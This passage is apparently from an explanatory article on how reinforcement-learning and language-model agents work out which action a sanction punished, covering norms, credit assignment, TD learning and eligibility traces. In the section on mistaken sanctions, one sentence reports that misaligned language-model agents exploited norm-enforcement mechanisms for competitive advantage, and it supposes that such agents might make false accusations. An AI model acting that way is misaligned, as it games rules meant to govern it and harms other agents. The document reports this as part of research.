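# How a learning agent can tell which of its actions a sanction punished

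## Norms, sanctions and the credit assignment problem

A social norm is a shared pattern of approving some behaviour and disapproving of other behaviour, which a group maintains through sanctions. A sanction is an act that shows another party disapproval of something it did; a positive sanction shows approval. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, count everything from imprisonment to smiles, frowns and gossip as sanctioning. An artificial agent that enters a group without knowing its norms can learn them from sanctions, provided it can tell what each sanction was for. An attribution is the agent's conclusion about what a sanction was for. Making the right attribution is a variant of the credit assignment problem, one of the oldest in machine learning, which is to work out how much each past action contributed to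 a later outcome.

### Norms that an agent has to discover

Designers can write some rules into an agent beforehand, but they mostly cannot do this with social norms. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of norms among agents built on language models, describes them as "unwritten, decentralized and adaptive". Leibo and colleagues emphasise that the content of norms is also largely arbitrary. Societies keep different and even opposite standards that work equally well, so an agent cannot deduce the local rule by asking what would do harm. *Reading the Room* (2026), which discusses how language models learn norms, points out that a sanction often carries no explicit information about which rule the offender broke. It also observes that groups class almost every behaviour as acceptable or not, so there are a great many rules that any one sanction could be enforcing.

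*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared discovering a norm with following a stated one. A newcomer joined a small simulated community, such as a café or a clothing shop, with one hidden norm from a set of fifty, such as which door to leave by or what shape of queue to form. It had 200 steps to work out the norm while pursuing its own errands, before being tested in new episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, finished its errands without violating the norm in 44.0% of the test episodes on familiar layouts. When the experimenters told it the norm, the figure rose to 90.7%. The gap arose under favourable conditions, since a red cross immediately and publicly marked every offender and never marked an agent that had kept the norm.

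Li and colleagues adopt an account in which a competent norm learner detects sanctions, attributes them to the behaviour that prompted them, and adjusts its later behaviour. A learner that detects sanctions well and adjusts promptly but attributes them badly will give up behaviour that was not being punished.

### How a reinforcement learner handles a loss

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The following simple example resembles the environments of published experiments on taboos. A forager is one of eight agents in a simulated field where many kinds of berry grow. Every berry is worth one point to whoever eats it. The group disapproves of eating purple berries, but the forager does not know this. It eats a purple berry at step 10 and a blue one at step 12, walks past another agent at step 13, and loses five points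 at step 14.

The *state* is the situation at a given step, here the positions of the agents and the berries. The forager usually observes only part of it. An *action* is what the forager does at that step, and the *reward* is the number it receives afterwards, which may be negative. The forager's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. All eight agents learn this way at once, each from its own reward, which makes this multi-agent reinforcement learning.

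The agent's aim is a policy that brings in as much reward as possible over time, and later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. The *discounted return* from step t adds them up:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and there are no rewards after step 14, the return from eating the purple berry is 1 + 0.81 − 3.28, or about −1.47. The return from eating the blue berry is 1 − 4.05, or −3.05, and the return from walking past the other agent is −4.5.

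Many algorithms keep a *value estimate*, a running prediction of the return that will follow a state, or an action taken in a state. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) describes how the agent learns by shifting this estimate part of the way towards the actual return. The difference between the return and the estimate is called the reward prediction error. Suppose the forager had expected a return of 1 from either berry and shifts its estimates by a tenth of the error. After one loss, its estimate falls to about 0.75 for the forbidden purple berry and about 0.60 for the harmless blue one, so the harmless berry now looks worse.

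Further experience can correct this. On days when the forager eats blue berries and no purple ones, the loss does not follow, and the estimate for blue recovers. The correction takes many episodes, though, and the forager's behaviour must vary enough for it to sometimes eat blue berries without purple ones. If it always eats blue soon after purple, it can never learn from rewards alone that the blue berries do not cause the loss.

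In *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, Schubert (2022) attributes errors in credit assignment to the use of time as a measure of relevance. The common method gives an action less credit the longer before the outcome it occurred, which works poorly when outcomes come late. It also works poorly when one wrong action spoils a whole sequence, because it assigns some of the blame to the correct actions that came before.

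### Minsky's problem

Marvin Minsky described the general problem in 1961. A game of chess or checkers ends in a win or a loss, but "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted in Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). A learning program has to divide the credit among those decisions. Minsky thought that equal shares would work only where the decisions were nearly independent of one another, and that programs of this sort were correspondingly weak at solving problems. The same problem arises with failure. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a cook who tastes a bad dish and has to find the step of the recipe that went wrong.

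Pignatelli and colleagues define credit as a measure of an action's influence on an outcome. They write it as a function K(c, a, g), which takes a context c, an action a and an outcome or goal g, and returns the influence, usually as a single number. For the forager, c could be the situation at step 10, a the eating of the purple berry, and g the loss at step 14. The credit assignment problem is to approximate K from experience. Researchers have proposed many versions of K. Ordinary value estimates are comparatively easy to learn, but they capture only correlations between actions and outcomes. A causal measure would be more reliable when circumstances change, but causes are hard to infer from correlations alone.

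The problem has two forms. *Temporal* credit assignment means working out which of the forager's actions over the preceding steps led to the loss. *Structural* credit assignment, as the term is often used of groups of agents, means working out which agent's actions led to it. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives an example of the structural problem, in which two collectors share one reward. Agent A sees a resource and mistakenly walks away from it just as agent B picks up another, which raises the shared reward by one. Agent A may then learn to walk away from resources. The problem is harder when the other agents are also learning, because the same action in the same place can then bring different results from one week to the next.

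The meaning of "structural" credit assignment varies. Pignatelli and colleagues use the term for assigning credit among the parameters inside a neural network, and treat the question of which agent was responsible as a separate problem. For sanctions, the relevant sense is the multi-agent one, assigning credit among agents. An agent may also have to work out both when the responsible action happened and who took it. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a method for doing both together when rewards are rare.

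Even a perfect solution to both would not give the forager everything it needs. Suppose that the agent it passed at step 13 took the five points to punish it for the purple berry, and could do so only at close range. The forager would have lost nothing if it had kept its distance, so a correct causal analysis assigns credit to the walk as well as the berry. But the sanction was for the berry, because which action a sanction punishes depends on what the sanctioner disapproves of as well as on what caused the loss. Chess has no counterpart to this disapproval.

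### Four questions about one loss

The forager therefore has to work out whether the loss was a sanction, which action it was for, whose standard it expressed, and whether the forager deserved it. A learner can get any one of these wrong while getting the others right, and each error leads to a different bad habit.

A *penalty* is any negative reward. Some penalties are sanctions, while others express no disapproval, such as losses from accidents, natural causes or a rival's attack. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, point out that not every action which punishes another agent is a sanctioning action. A car horn, for example, may rebuke a driver or warn of danger, and the driver may feel punished either way. Similarly, a forager that loses points to another agent for eating purple berries may mistake the sanction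 for a robbery. It then learns to avoid that agent and keeps eating purple berries out of its reach. Because avoiding the sanctioner does reduce the number of penalties, the forager's rewards reinforce this habit even though it has not learned the norm.

A plain reinforcement learner also receives both ordinary losses and sanctions as reductions in reward. Li and colleagues trained deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action, on a reward that subtracted points for violations and for collisions with other agents. One version completed 10.7% of its goals on familiar layouts, against 100% when they removed both penalties. Because they removed the penalties together, the comparison cannot show whether the network failed because it could not tell them apart or because it learned to avoid moving.

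Finding the action behind a sanction is the part of the task closest to Minsky's problem. The forager's sanction comes four steps after the action it punishes, and the delay can be far longer. Vinitsky and colleagues mention a diner who leaves a one-star review several days after a meal. A forager that blames the most recent berry will stop eating blue berries, lose a source of food and keep breaking the norm. A more cautious forager might stop eating both kinds. It would then comply perfectly, and its mistake would show only when it began to sanction others. The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues built learn to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and they have a built-in motive to punish what they expect the group to disapprove of. If such an agent wrongly classified eating blue berries as disapproved, it could punish its neighbours for it and so pass the error on.

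The learner also has to work out whether a sanction reflects the group's standard or only the sanctioning agent's. Suppose that all seven of the other agents object to purple berries and one of them also objects to yellow. A forager sanctioned by that agent for eating yellow berries may mistake the objection for the group's and stop eating them everywhere. It can also make the opposite error, taking the ban on purple for one agent's dislike and avoiding purple berries only in front of the agent that enforced it. Comparing several sanctioners helps, but two agents may apply the same norm and still react differently because, as Leibo and colleagues stress, what counts as appropriate varies with the situation and with the role of the person acting.

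Finally, the sanction may be mistaken, meaning that the forager did not break the norm. Sanctioners often judge by the traces of an act rather than by seeing it. In an example from Vinitsky and colleagues, an adult who meets a child with chocolate all over its face need not have seen the child steal the cookie. Traces can mislead sanctioners, as when a forager with blue juice on its hands is taken for an eater of purple berries. If the forager assumes that it must have broken some rule, it will settle on one that does not exist, perhaps a ban on eating near water. Random mistakes tend to average out over many episodes, but deliberate false sanctions need not. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms for competitive advantage, without explicit training or prompting to do so. If agents do this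 through false accusations, the undeserved sanctions will follow a pattern that a learner can easily mistake for a norm.

An agent can also come to believe in a norm that does not exist, even when every sanction is correct. In one NormGym episode with only correct sanctions, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within a distance of six of a member of another social group, although there was no such norm. It held this belief from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 moves that broke the supposed rule and were not penalised. It changed its mind only when one of its own moves was penalised.

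## What makes a penalty a sanction

A learner needs a criterion to tell sanctions from other losses, and researchers have proposed three. Game theorists usually treat a sanction as a change in payoffs, which makes it a negative reward like any other. Vinitsky and colleagues define it as an event that every agent in the group knows to be a sanction. Leibo and colleagues treat it as a piece of information, recognisable by its effect on the later behaviour of anyone who learns of it.

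### Sanctions as changes in payoff

On the payoff account, a sanction is meant to make the disapproved act leave the agent worse off. If an act brings a benefit b and a sanction of size L follows it with probability q, the agent loses on average once qL is greater than b. A forager that gains one point from eating a purple berry and loses five if punished does better to leave the berry alone when the group punishes more than one violation in five.

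Sanctions can also stabilise cooperation in this way. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. A heavy enough penalty for defecting makes cooperation the better choice for each. Leibo and colleagues describe theories of this type as ones in which sanctioning changes the rules of the game and so supports outcomes that would otherwise be unstable.

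Defining a sanction as a negative reward suits reinforcement learning, because the agent already learns from rewards. But the definition is too broad, since a poisonous berry and a thief also bring negative rewards. Requiring that another agent cause the loss excludes the berry but not the thief. Requiring that the loss depend on what the victim did is also not enough, because a rival guarding a berry patch attacks only those who come near.

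Some sanctions involve no immediate negative reward. In the two simulated games that Vinitsky and colleagues used, agents punish one another by zapping them with a short-range beam. The first zap freezes its target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. If the target is zapped again before the mark fades, it loses ten points and is removed from the game for 25 steps. An agent zapped once loses only what it could have earned while frozen.

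### Sanctions as events that everyone recognises

Vinitsky and colleagues state their definition as an extension of the Markov game, the standard model of several agents acting in one environment. It has the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the next state depends on what all the agents do. Nothing in this model separates a sanction from any other cause of reward, so the extended version, the *Markov game with sanctions*, adds three elements:

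- A *sanctioning opportunity* is a pair (i, j) in which agent i is in a position to punish agent j. The set of such pairs in state s is J(s), which may be empty. In the zapping games, i has an opportunity only while j is within range of its beam.
- A *disapproval event* occurs when i has an opportunity and punishes j with its next action, written Z = 1. If i has the opportunity and does not punish, the result is an *approval event*, Z = 0.
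- The *context* C(s, i, j) is what i had to go on when it decided. In general this is everything that i has observed and done so far. In the zapping games the current view is enough, because agents change colour according to what they last did.

The model assumes common knowledge of which events are sanctions, meaning that every agent knows which events are sanctions, knows that the others know, and so on. If the sanctions are also public, every agent receives a list after each step. Its entries have the form (i, j, c, z) and record who could have sanctioned whom, in what context, and whether they did. The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues built learn the group's standards from this list.

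Under these definitions, doing nothing counts as approval. If a forager eats a purple berry with four neighbours in range and none of them reacts, the list gains four approval events, whether or not the neighbours noticed. A norm that the group enforces only occasionally will therefore leave mostly approvals on the list.

The entries also don't record which act was sanctioned, so even a learner with the complete list has to infer this from context. This is easy when the forbidden act changes the offender's colour. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their agents depend on such a visible cue, which limits the norms they can learn.

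The modeller decides which events are sanctions, and in these games every zap counts as disapproval, even when an agent zaps another to compete for food. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the earliest pattern their agents learned may have been as simple as zapping anyone who might compete for a berry in view. It can therefore be common knowledge that an event counts as a sanction even if the agent responsible was not expressing disapproval.

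### Sanctions as information

Leibo and colleagues use a different model of the individual, in which a person's behaviour comes from a predictor, p, that resembles a language model. Given a context c, which contains the situation, relevant memories and the person's role, p assigns probabilities to possible actions. The person then does what p rates as likely for someone like them.

A sanction is socially caused information s that, when it enters an agent's context, reverses which of two actions the agent is more likely to take. For example, the forager would be more likely to eat a purple berry than a blue one without s, but more likely to eat the blue one with s. Whether s expresses approval or disapproval is itself a convention, which people learn from those around them.

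An actor is sensitive to a sanction in context c if acquiring extra memories in which some person did action a and the response s followed makes the actor less likely to do a in that context. The person in the memories can be a stranger, and the actor need not have lost anything.

The two definitions do not quite match. Suppose a frown lowers the probability of eating purple from 0.9 to 0.6. The actor is sensitive to the frown, but it is not a sanction by the reversal test because purple is still the more likely choice. The weaker condition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "sanction", since people often persist in behaviour that others frown on.

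Leibo and colleagues use this account to argue more broadly against scalar reward, the single number that an agent is supposed to maximise. They object that the theorist has to supply the numbers from outside the theory. Evidence rarely settles what the numbers should be, and small changes in their order can alter the results dramatically. A fixed reward function also doesn't explain where preferences come from or why they change. They add that it is difficult to explain how people learn norms by watching others with standard reinforcement learning.

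Finally, Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory explains the effects of incentives more simply. If a goal such as maximising profit appears in the context, the predictor will produce goal-directed behaviour, because it has learned how people with such goals act. This one mechanism replaces two assumptions, a built-in drive to maximise and a reward function.

The parsimony argument is questionable because the predictor is simple only if we ignore the vast body of human culture it was trained on. The point about bystanders applies to learners whose only evidence is their own reward, but not to reinforcement learning in general, since an agent can receive other agents' sanctions as observations, as those of Vinitsky and colleagues do. The case is evidence against equating sanctions with reward, but it does not show that an agent cannot learn norms from reward.

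### A horn, a rival and an overheard remark

Vinitsky and colleagues observe that a car horn is unpleasant mostly because drivers know what honking means. A driver who is honked at may feel guilty, or angry at the accusation. But a honk can also be a warning, and two drivers can disagree about whether the one they just heard was a warning or a rebuke. On the payoff account, both are the same unpleasant noise, so a learner would avoid whatever it was doing before either one. Common knowledge distinguishes them only when the drivers agree, so it doesn't help in ambiguous cases. Human drivers usually work out the meaning from the situation, and an angry driver may add a rude gesture to show that the honk is a rebuke.

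On the information account, we can in principle tell whether a horn was a warning or a rebuke by what it changes. A warning makes the driver brake now but has little effect on how they drive the next day. A rebuke for cutting in makes them less likely to cut in whenever a similar situation arises. This comparison does not help a newcomer, who has to know what the horn meant before drawing the right lesson from it.

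A rival's attack over food is harder to exclude. Suppose the forager approaches a bush and an agent that wants the berries zaps it. The forager loses as much as it would from a sanction, and the Markov game counts the zap as disapproval. The attack also meets the formal condition for sensitivity, because the memory of it comes from a social event and makes the forager less likely to approach the bush. Leibo and colleagues exclude it because they hold that a sanction has to convey disapproval and that a norm requires a conventional pattern of sanctioning that applies even among strangers. A learner can look for signs of such a pattern by checking whether agents punish when they have nothing to gain, as those enforcing a norm often will and a rival after food will not.

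People respond to this difference. Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022), in *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, ran an online experiment with 883 participants in groups of three. One player chose between a project that paid everyone £8 and an exclusive project that paid £12 to the chooser and one other player but £6 to the third. Beforehand, another player could impose a £2 fee on each of the two who would benefit from the exclusive project. In one version, the player who set the fee was the one left out, and would gain if it deterred the chooser from the exclusive project. In the other, that player was a beneficiary, and the fee could only help a passive third party. The chooser faced identical payoffs in both versions and always earned more from the exclusive project.

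Compared with no fee, the self-serving fee reduced the social stigma of the selfish choice, but the fee on behalf of a third party did not. The self-serving fee was also more likely to backfire, leading people who would otherwise have shared to choose the exclusive project. If only the chooser's monetary payoffs mattered, the two fees should have had the same effect.

Nosenzo and colleagues express the chooser's net gain from the exclusive project as 4 − f − kS, where f is the fee, S is the stigma and k is the chooser's sensitivity to it. If k is 1 and S is 4.5 without a fee, the net gain is −0.5 and the chooser shares. If a fee of 2 lowers S to 1.5, the net gain becomes 0.5 and the chooser switches to the exclusive project. A defender of the payoff account can treat stigma as one more deduction from the payoff, as this formula does, but the size of that deduction depends on what people take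 the fee to mean.

Leibo and colleagues describe a case in which someone tells a friend that the prime minister's conduct was inappropriate. The prime minister does not hear the remark, but the friend learns something about what people expect of a prime minister, which may affect how the friend votes or whom the friend criticises. Of the three accounts, only the information account counts the remark as a sanction. The payoff account excludes it because neither the prime minister nor the friend loses anything by it. The Markov game does not cover it either. Vinitsky and colleagues liken their public list to gossip, but gossip in their model spreads news of a punishment that one agent inflicted on another, whereas here the remark is the only sanction.

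### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can also lose its meaning as a sanction while its size stays the same. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to wait with the children when parents arrived after closing time. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of ten shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late, and the other four did not. Twelve weeks later, the six centres withdrew the fine.

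Before the fine, these six centres each averaged 8 late arrivals a week. The average rose to about 16 while the fine was in force and was about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. The control centres showed no such rise. If the fine had been only an added cost, lateness should have fallen and then returned to its earlier level.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and conclude that they cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is that the fine changed what parents believed about the owner. The contract did not cover lateness, so parents may have feared something serious, such as the exclusion of their child. Once the owner introduced the fine, they could conclude that ten shekels was the worst that would happen, and they had no reason to change their minds when the owner withdrew it. This explanation is compatible with the payoff account, since the parents are still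 weighing the consequences of being late and have only revised their estimate of the worst one.

The second explanation is that the fine changed the norm. Parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they should not abuse. The fine turned it into a service with a price, which people may buy as often as they like. Gneezy and Rustichini need a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why lateness stayed high when the service became free again.

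*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) provides experimental evidence for the price interpretation. Subjects were paid in advance for a task, and those who did not do it kept the money but left their partner with extra work. Average performance was the same whether the contract specified no payment for breach, a low payment or a proportional one, but different types of subjects responded in opposite ways. When the payment went to the partner, subjects who cared about others complied less and selfish subjects complied more. When it went to the experimenter instead, and so could not be seen as compensation, the subjects who cared about others complied more.

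Renaming a penalty may not be enough to produce this effect. *Fee vs Fine*, which tested penalties for taking money, found that a fee persuaded more people to stop than a fine did, while both provoked the opposite reaction to a similar degree. Changes in perceived norms explained part of each reaction but not the difference between fee and fine. Not every fine acts as a price, either. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and survey experiments modelled on the day-care case have found that fines deter.

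### Whether a learner needs the distinction

For an agent that only maximises its return, every sanction is a price. This may not matter if all that the group wants is compliance, and there is a simple argument that such an agent has no need to tell sanctions from ordinary losses:

1. The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return.
2. The expected return of an action depends on the size, probability and timing of the rewards that follow, and not on why other agents caused them.
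3. With enough varied experience, the agent can estimate the expected return of each action in each situation without knowing what caused its losses.
4. If a group sanctions violations often and heavily enough, a violation has a lower expected return than compliance.
5. The agent will therefore learn to comply without distinguishing sanctions from ordinary losses.

The argument works for a stable group in a familiar place. The objections concern what happens when the group is unstable or the place is unfamiliar, and what a group needs from its members besides compliance.

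One objection is that the agent will break the norm when nobody is watching. If J(s) contains no pair in which the forager is the target, and eating a purple berry leaves no trace, the expected loss from a sanction is zero, so a forager that can tell when it is alone will eat the berry. Recognising sanctions would not prevent this by itself, since an agent can know that the group disapproves of an act and still do it in private. The objection is therefore to the first premise. To comply in private, an agent needs a motive other than return, but it would also need to know which acts the group disapproves of.

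The distinction matters more directly when the agent moves to a new situation. Suppose that rivals take ten points from the forager with probability 0.06 at any step, and that sanctioners take ten points with probability 0.04 after it eats a purple berry. The expected loss after a purple berry is then 1.0 point, with 0.6 from rivals and 0.4 from sanctions. If the same group moves to a field without rivals, the expected loss falls to 0.4. If the forager instead joins a group that has no taboo but the same number of rivals, the expected loss is 0.6. A forager that stored only the total will predict a loss of 1.0 in both places until it learns otherwise from new experience.

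A similar problem arises when the sanctioners leave or the group drops the taboo. A forager that has learned to avoid purple berries gets no evidence that they are now safe. It could occasionally try one, but learning this way is slow. Even without rivals to complicate the inference, it would have to eat about 74 purple berries without a loss before such a run had less than a 5% chance of happening under the old taboo. An agent that knew its losses had been sanctions could instead check whether others were still being punished, or notice that the enforcers had gone.

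The hardest objection to answer is about enforcement. Leibo and colleagues hold that a norm lasts only while enough people classify behaviour in the same way and sanction it accordingly. A member of the group may therefore have to punish others as well as comply. The forager can learn from its own losses to avoid both purple berries and a rival's bush, but it can't learn from them which of the two to punish in a neighbour. A defender of the argument could reply that enforcement becomes part of the expected return if the group also punishes members who fail to enforce the norm, but the agent still has to recognise which acts by others call for a sanction.

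### Noise and confounding

The third premise relies on varied experience to produce accurate estimates. How accurate they are depends on how the ordinary losses relate to the forbidden act. If the two causes never occur together, the probabilities above imply that 40% of losses after a purple berry are sanctions (0.04 out of 0.10). But if the forager eats purple berries on one step in ten, sanctions make up only about 6% of all its losses, so it would nearly always be wrong if it treated every loss as a sanction.

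The agent can still learn to avoid purple berries by comparing them with blue ones. Both are worth one point, so only the losses matter. The table shows three cases, which differ only in how often rivals attack after a blue berry. In each, the probability of a sanction is 0.04 after a purple berry and zero after a blue one.

| Where rivals attack | Attack after purple | Attack after blue | Expected loss, purple | Expected loss, blue | Difference |
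|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally everywhere | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mostly near purple berries | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mostly near blue berries | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

When rivals attack equally everywhere, their attacks are noise. They add 0.6 to the expected loss from each berry, so the expected difference is still the 0.4 due to sanctions, but the estimate of it is less precise. A loss of ten with probability q has a variance of 100q(1 − q), which is 9.0 for purple berries and 5.64 for blue. The forager would need about 366 trials of each berry for the difference of 0.4 to reach twice its standard error, compared with 96 without rivals. Noise therefore makes learning almost four times slower in this example, but the forager can overcome it with more experience.

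In the second case, the rivals confound the estimate. Eating purple berries brings the forager close to them, so their attacks no longer cancel. The difference is 0.8, but only half of it is due to sanctions, and more trials will bring the estimate closer to 0.8, not to 0.4. This does no harm to a forager that cares only about its return in this field, because eating purple berries really does lower its return by that much. But the estimate will mislead a forager that uses it to judge how strongly the group disapproves, or that applies it to a field where the rivals live somewhere else.

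Confounding can also hide a norm completely. If most of the group obeys the taboo, crowding may make competition at the blue bushes fierce. In the third case, this competition lowers the forager's reward by exactly as much as the sanctions do, so its rewards give it no reason to prefer blue.

In both cases, the forager can solve the problem by comparing purple and blue berries at the same distance from rivals, where the difference is again 0.4. To do this, it has to observe where the rivals are and sometimes find both kinds of berry in similar surroundings. If every purple bush is on the rivals' ground and every blue bush is far from it, the forager can't make this comparison, however much experience it has.

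## Late sanctions

So far, the comparisons between purple and blue berries have matched each loss to the berry the forager had just eaten. A late sanction breaks this match because the offender does other things before it arrives. The delay is the number of time steps between the sanctioned action and the sanction. Nearly all methods for dealing with delay come from general reinforcement learning, where researchers built and tested them on delayed rewards of any kind. We therefore have to infer from how these methods work what they would do with a sanction.

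### Passing a penalty back step by step

Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates a value estimate after every step, without waiting for the episode to end. In its one-step form, the agent compares its estimate for the current state with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the next state:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

Here V(s) is the estimated return from state s, δ is the TD error, and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error added to the estimate. The update uses the estimate for the next state in place of all later rewards, so the effect of a penalty moves back only one step per episode.

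Suppose the forager repeats the same route every day, all its estimates start at zero, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. If we ignore the value of the berries, the first loss of five points at step 14 lowers the estimate for that step to −0.5. The next day, the estimate for step 13 falls by 0.045, because that step now leads to a state with a negative estimate. The estimate for the purple berry at step 10 doesn't change until the fifth day, when it falls by just 0.00003. It keeps falling on later days until it settles at −3.28, the correctly discounted penalty.

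With a delay of 100 steps, the penalty would take 101 days to first reach the berry. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) states that, in general, the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the length of the chain. Correcting the estimate takes even longer, and *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates required for this grows exponentially with the delay.

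Eligibility traces speed up the process. A trace is a short-term memory of how recently the agent took each action in each state. It fades at every step and rises by one whenever the agent repeats the action:

eₜ(s, a) = γλeₜ₋₁(s, a) + 1, if the agent takes action a in state s at step t

eₜ(s, a) = γλeₜ₋₁(s, a), otherwise

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδₜeₜ(s, a), for every s and a

Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the memory fades. When λ is 0, only the latest action has a trace and the method reduces to one-step TD. Subramanian and colleagues report that neuroscientists have found signals resembling eligibility traces in several brain regions, including the prefrontal cortex and the striatum.

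If λ is 0.8 and γ is still 0.9, each trace shrinks by a factor of 0.72 per step. When the forager loses five points at step 14, its traces are 0.72 for walking past the other agent, 0.52 for the blue berry and 0.27 for the purple berry. The three estimates fall by 0.36, 0.26 and 0.13. The penalty now lowers the estimate for the purple berry on the first day, but it lowers the estimate for the harmless blue berry by nearly twice as much.

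A third approach, used in the first berry example, waits until the episode ends and then updates towards the actual return. Such whole-episode methods, or Monte Carlo methods, correspond to a λ of 1. The table shows what share of a penalty each of the three approaches counts against an earlier action after one episode, before multiplying by the learning rate. It assumes a γ of 0.99.

| Delay in steps | One-step TD | Trace with λ = 0.95 | Whole-episode return |
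|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.37 |

In the last row, discounting alone leaves 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37 of the penalty. The trace leaves (0.99 × 0.95)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.002.

If the agent can observe the full state, the fading of the trace only slows learning. Over many episodes the estimates for the steps in between also fall, and the action ends up with the same 0.37. The discount is permanent, because it is part of what the agent is trying to maximise, so a long delay can keep a sanction from deterring the agent even when it knows exactly what the sanction was for. A five-point sanction that arrives 100 steps late counts as 1.83 points, which is enough to deter the forager from eating a one-point berry if the sanction is certain. If only half of all violations are sanctioned, the expected penalty is 0.92 points and the forager does better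 to eat the berry. With a γ of 0.9, even a certain sanction would have to exceed 37,000 points to deter it.

### Bias and variance

An estimate is biased if it is wrong on average, and it has high variance if it swings widely from one episode to the next. One-step TD has low variance because each update depends on one reward and one stored estimate, but it is biased while the stored estimate is wrong. A whole-episode return has no such bias, but it has high variance because it includes every random gain and loss in the episode. Traces allow a compromise, since a higher λ reduces bias and increases variance.

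*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a test environment that shows how serious the variance can be. An episode lasts 50 steps, and only the first action matters. The right choice earns 0.02 points at the end of the episode, and the wrong one loses 0.02. At every other step the agent gains 0.12 or loses 0.08 at random. The choice changes the return by 0.04, while the random rewards give the return a standard deviation of about 0.7. An agent that compared average returns would need about 2,500 episodes with each choice before the difference reached twice its standard error. A forager sanctioned at the end of a busy day faces much the same problem.

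The bias of one-step TD can also be permanent. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, point out that TD methods rely on the current state containing everything relevant to the future. Suppose that at step 13 the forager cannot see or remember whether it ate a purple berry at step 10. Its estimate for step 13 is then an average over days with and without a violation. One-step TD passes this average back whether or not the forager ate the berry, so it never attributes the penalty to the purple berry, however many episodes the forager has. Traces and whole-episode returns avoid the problem by linking the penalty to the berry directly. Any lasting sign of the violation, such as the change of colour in the experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues, also avoids it.

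### Equal blame and human learners

The simplest way to assign credit without considering time is to give every decision in an episode the same amount. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that common methods for training language models do this with every token of a response.

*Credit Assignment* (Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2023) compared several rules with people's behaviour. In two online experiments, 400 participants moved around a grid of 11 by 11 cells that held four hidden targets of different value. Each participant played the same grid for 40 episodes, each of which ended when they reached a target or had made 31 moves. In the simple grids the best target was slightly further away than the nearest distractor, and in the complex ones it was much further. Participants in the first experiment saw the whole grid, while those in the second saw only their current cell.

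The researchers ran four models on the same task. Three chose moves by retrieving similar past decisions, with recent and frequent ones easier to retrieve. One of these gave every decision in a successful episode the full value of the target, another reduced the value by 1% for each step before the end, and the third used TD errors. The fourth model was Q-learning, a standard TD method. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that equal credit matched human performance best. The two TD models began far below the human level and later overtook it, while the equal-credit model reproduced people's early success and, in the simple grids, the shape of their learning curve.

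The averages give the conclusion less support. In the first experiment, people reached the best target in 71% of episodes on simple grids, compared with 80% for equal credit, 68% for the TD version of the recall model and 67% for Q-learning. On complex grids, people reached it in 48% of episodes, compared with 73% for equal credit, 62% for the TD version of the recall model and 61% for Q-learning. In both experiments and at both levels of difficulty, the TD models were closer to people on this measure than equal credit was.

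Equal credit also produced poor routes. On the simple grids of the first experiment, people took a shortest path to the best target in 66% of episodes, while the equal-credit model did so in 14%. Equal credit rewards a wasted step on the way to a target as much as a necessary one, so it does little to discourage wasted steps. A forager that learned this way from sanctions would instead blame harmless actions, because a sanction for one purple berry would count against everything else it did that day. The participants learned mainly from rewards, so experiments with delayed punishment are needed to test whether people spread blame as they spread credit.

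### Moving the penalty to where it became likely

More elaborate methods try to learn which actions mattered. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed moving the penalty itself. Their method, RUDDER, takes a reward away from the step at which it arrives and divides it among the steps that changed how likely it was. In the ideal case the new reward at each step is, on average, the change in the expected return:

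r′ₜ = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

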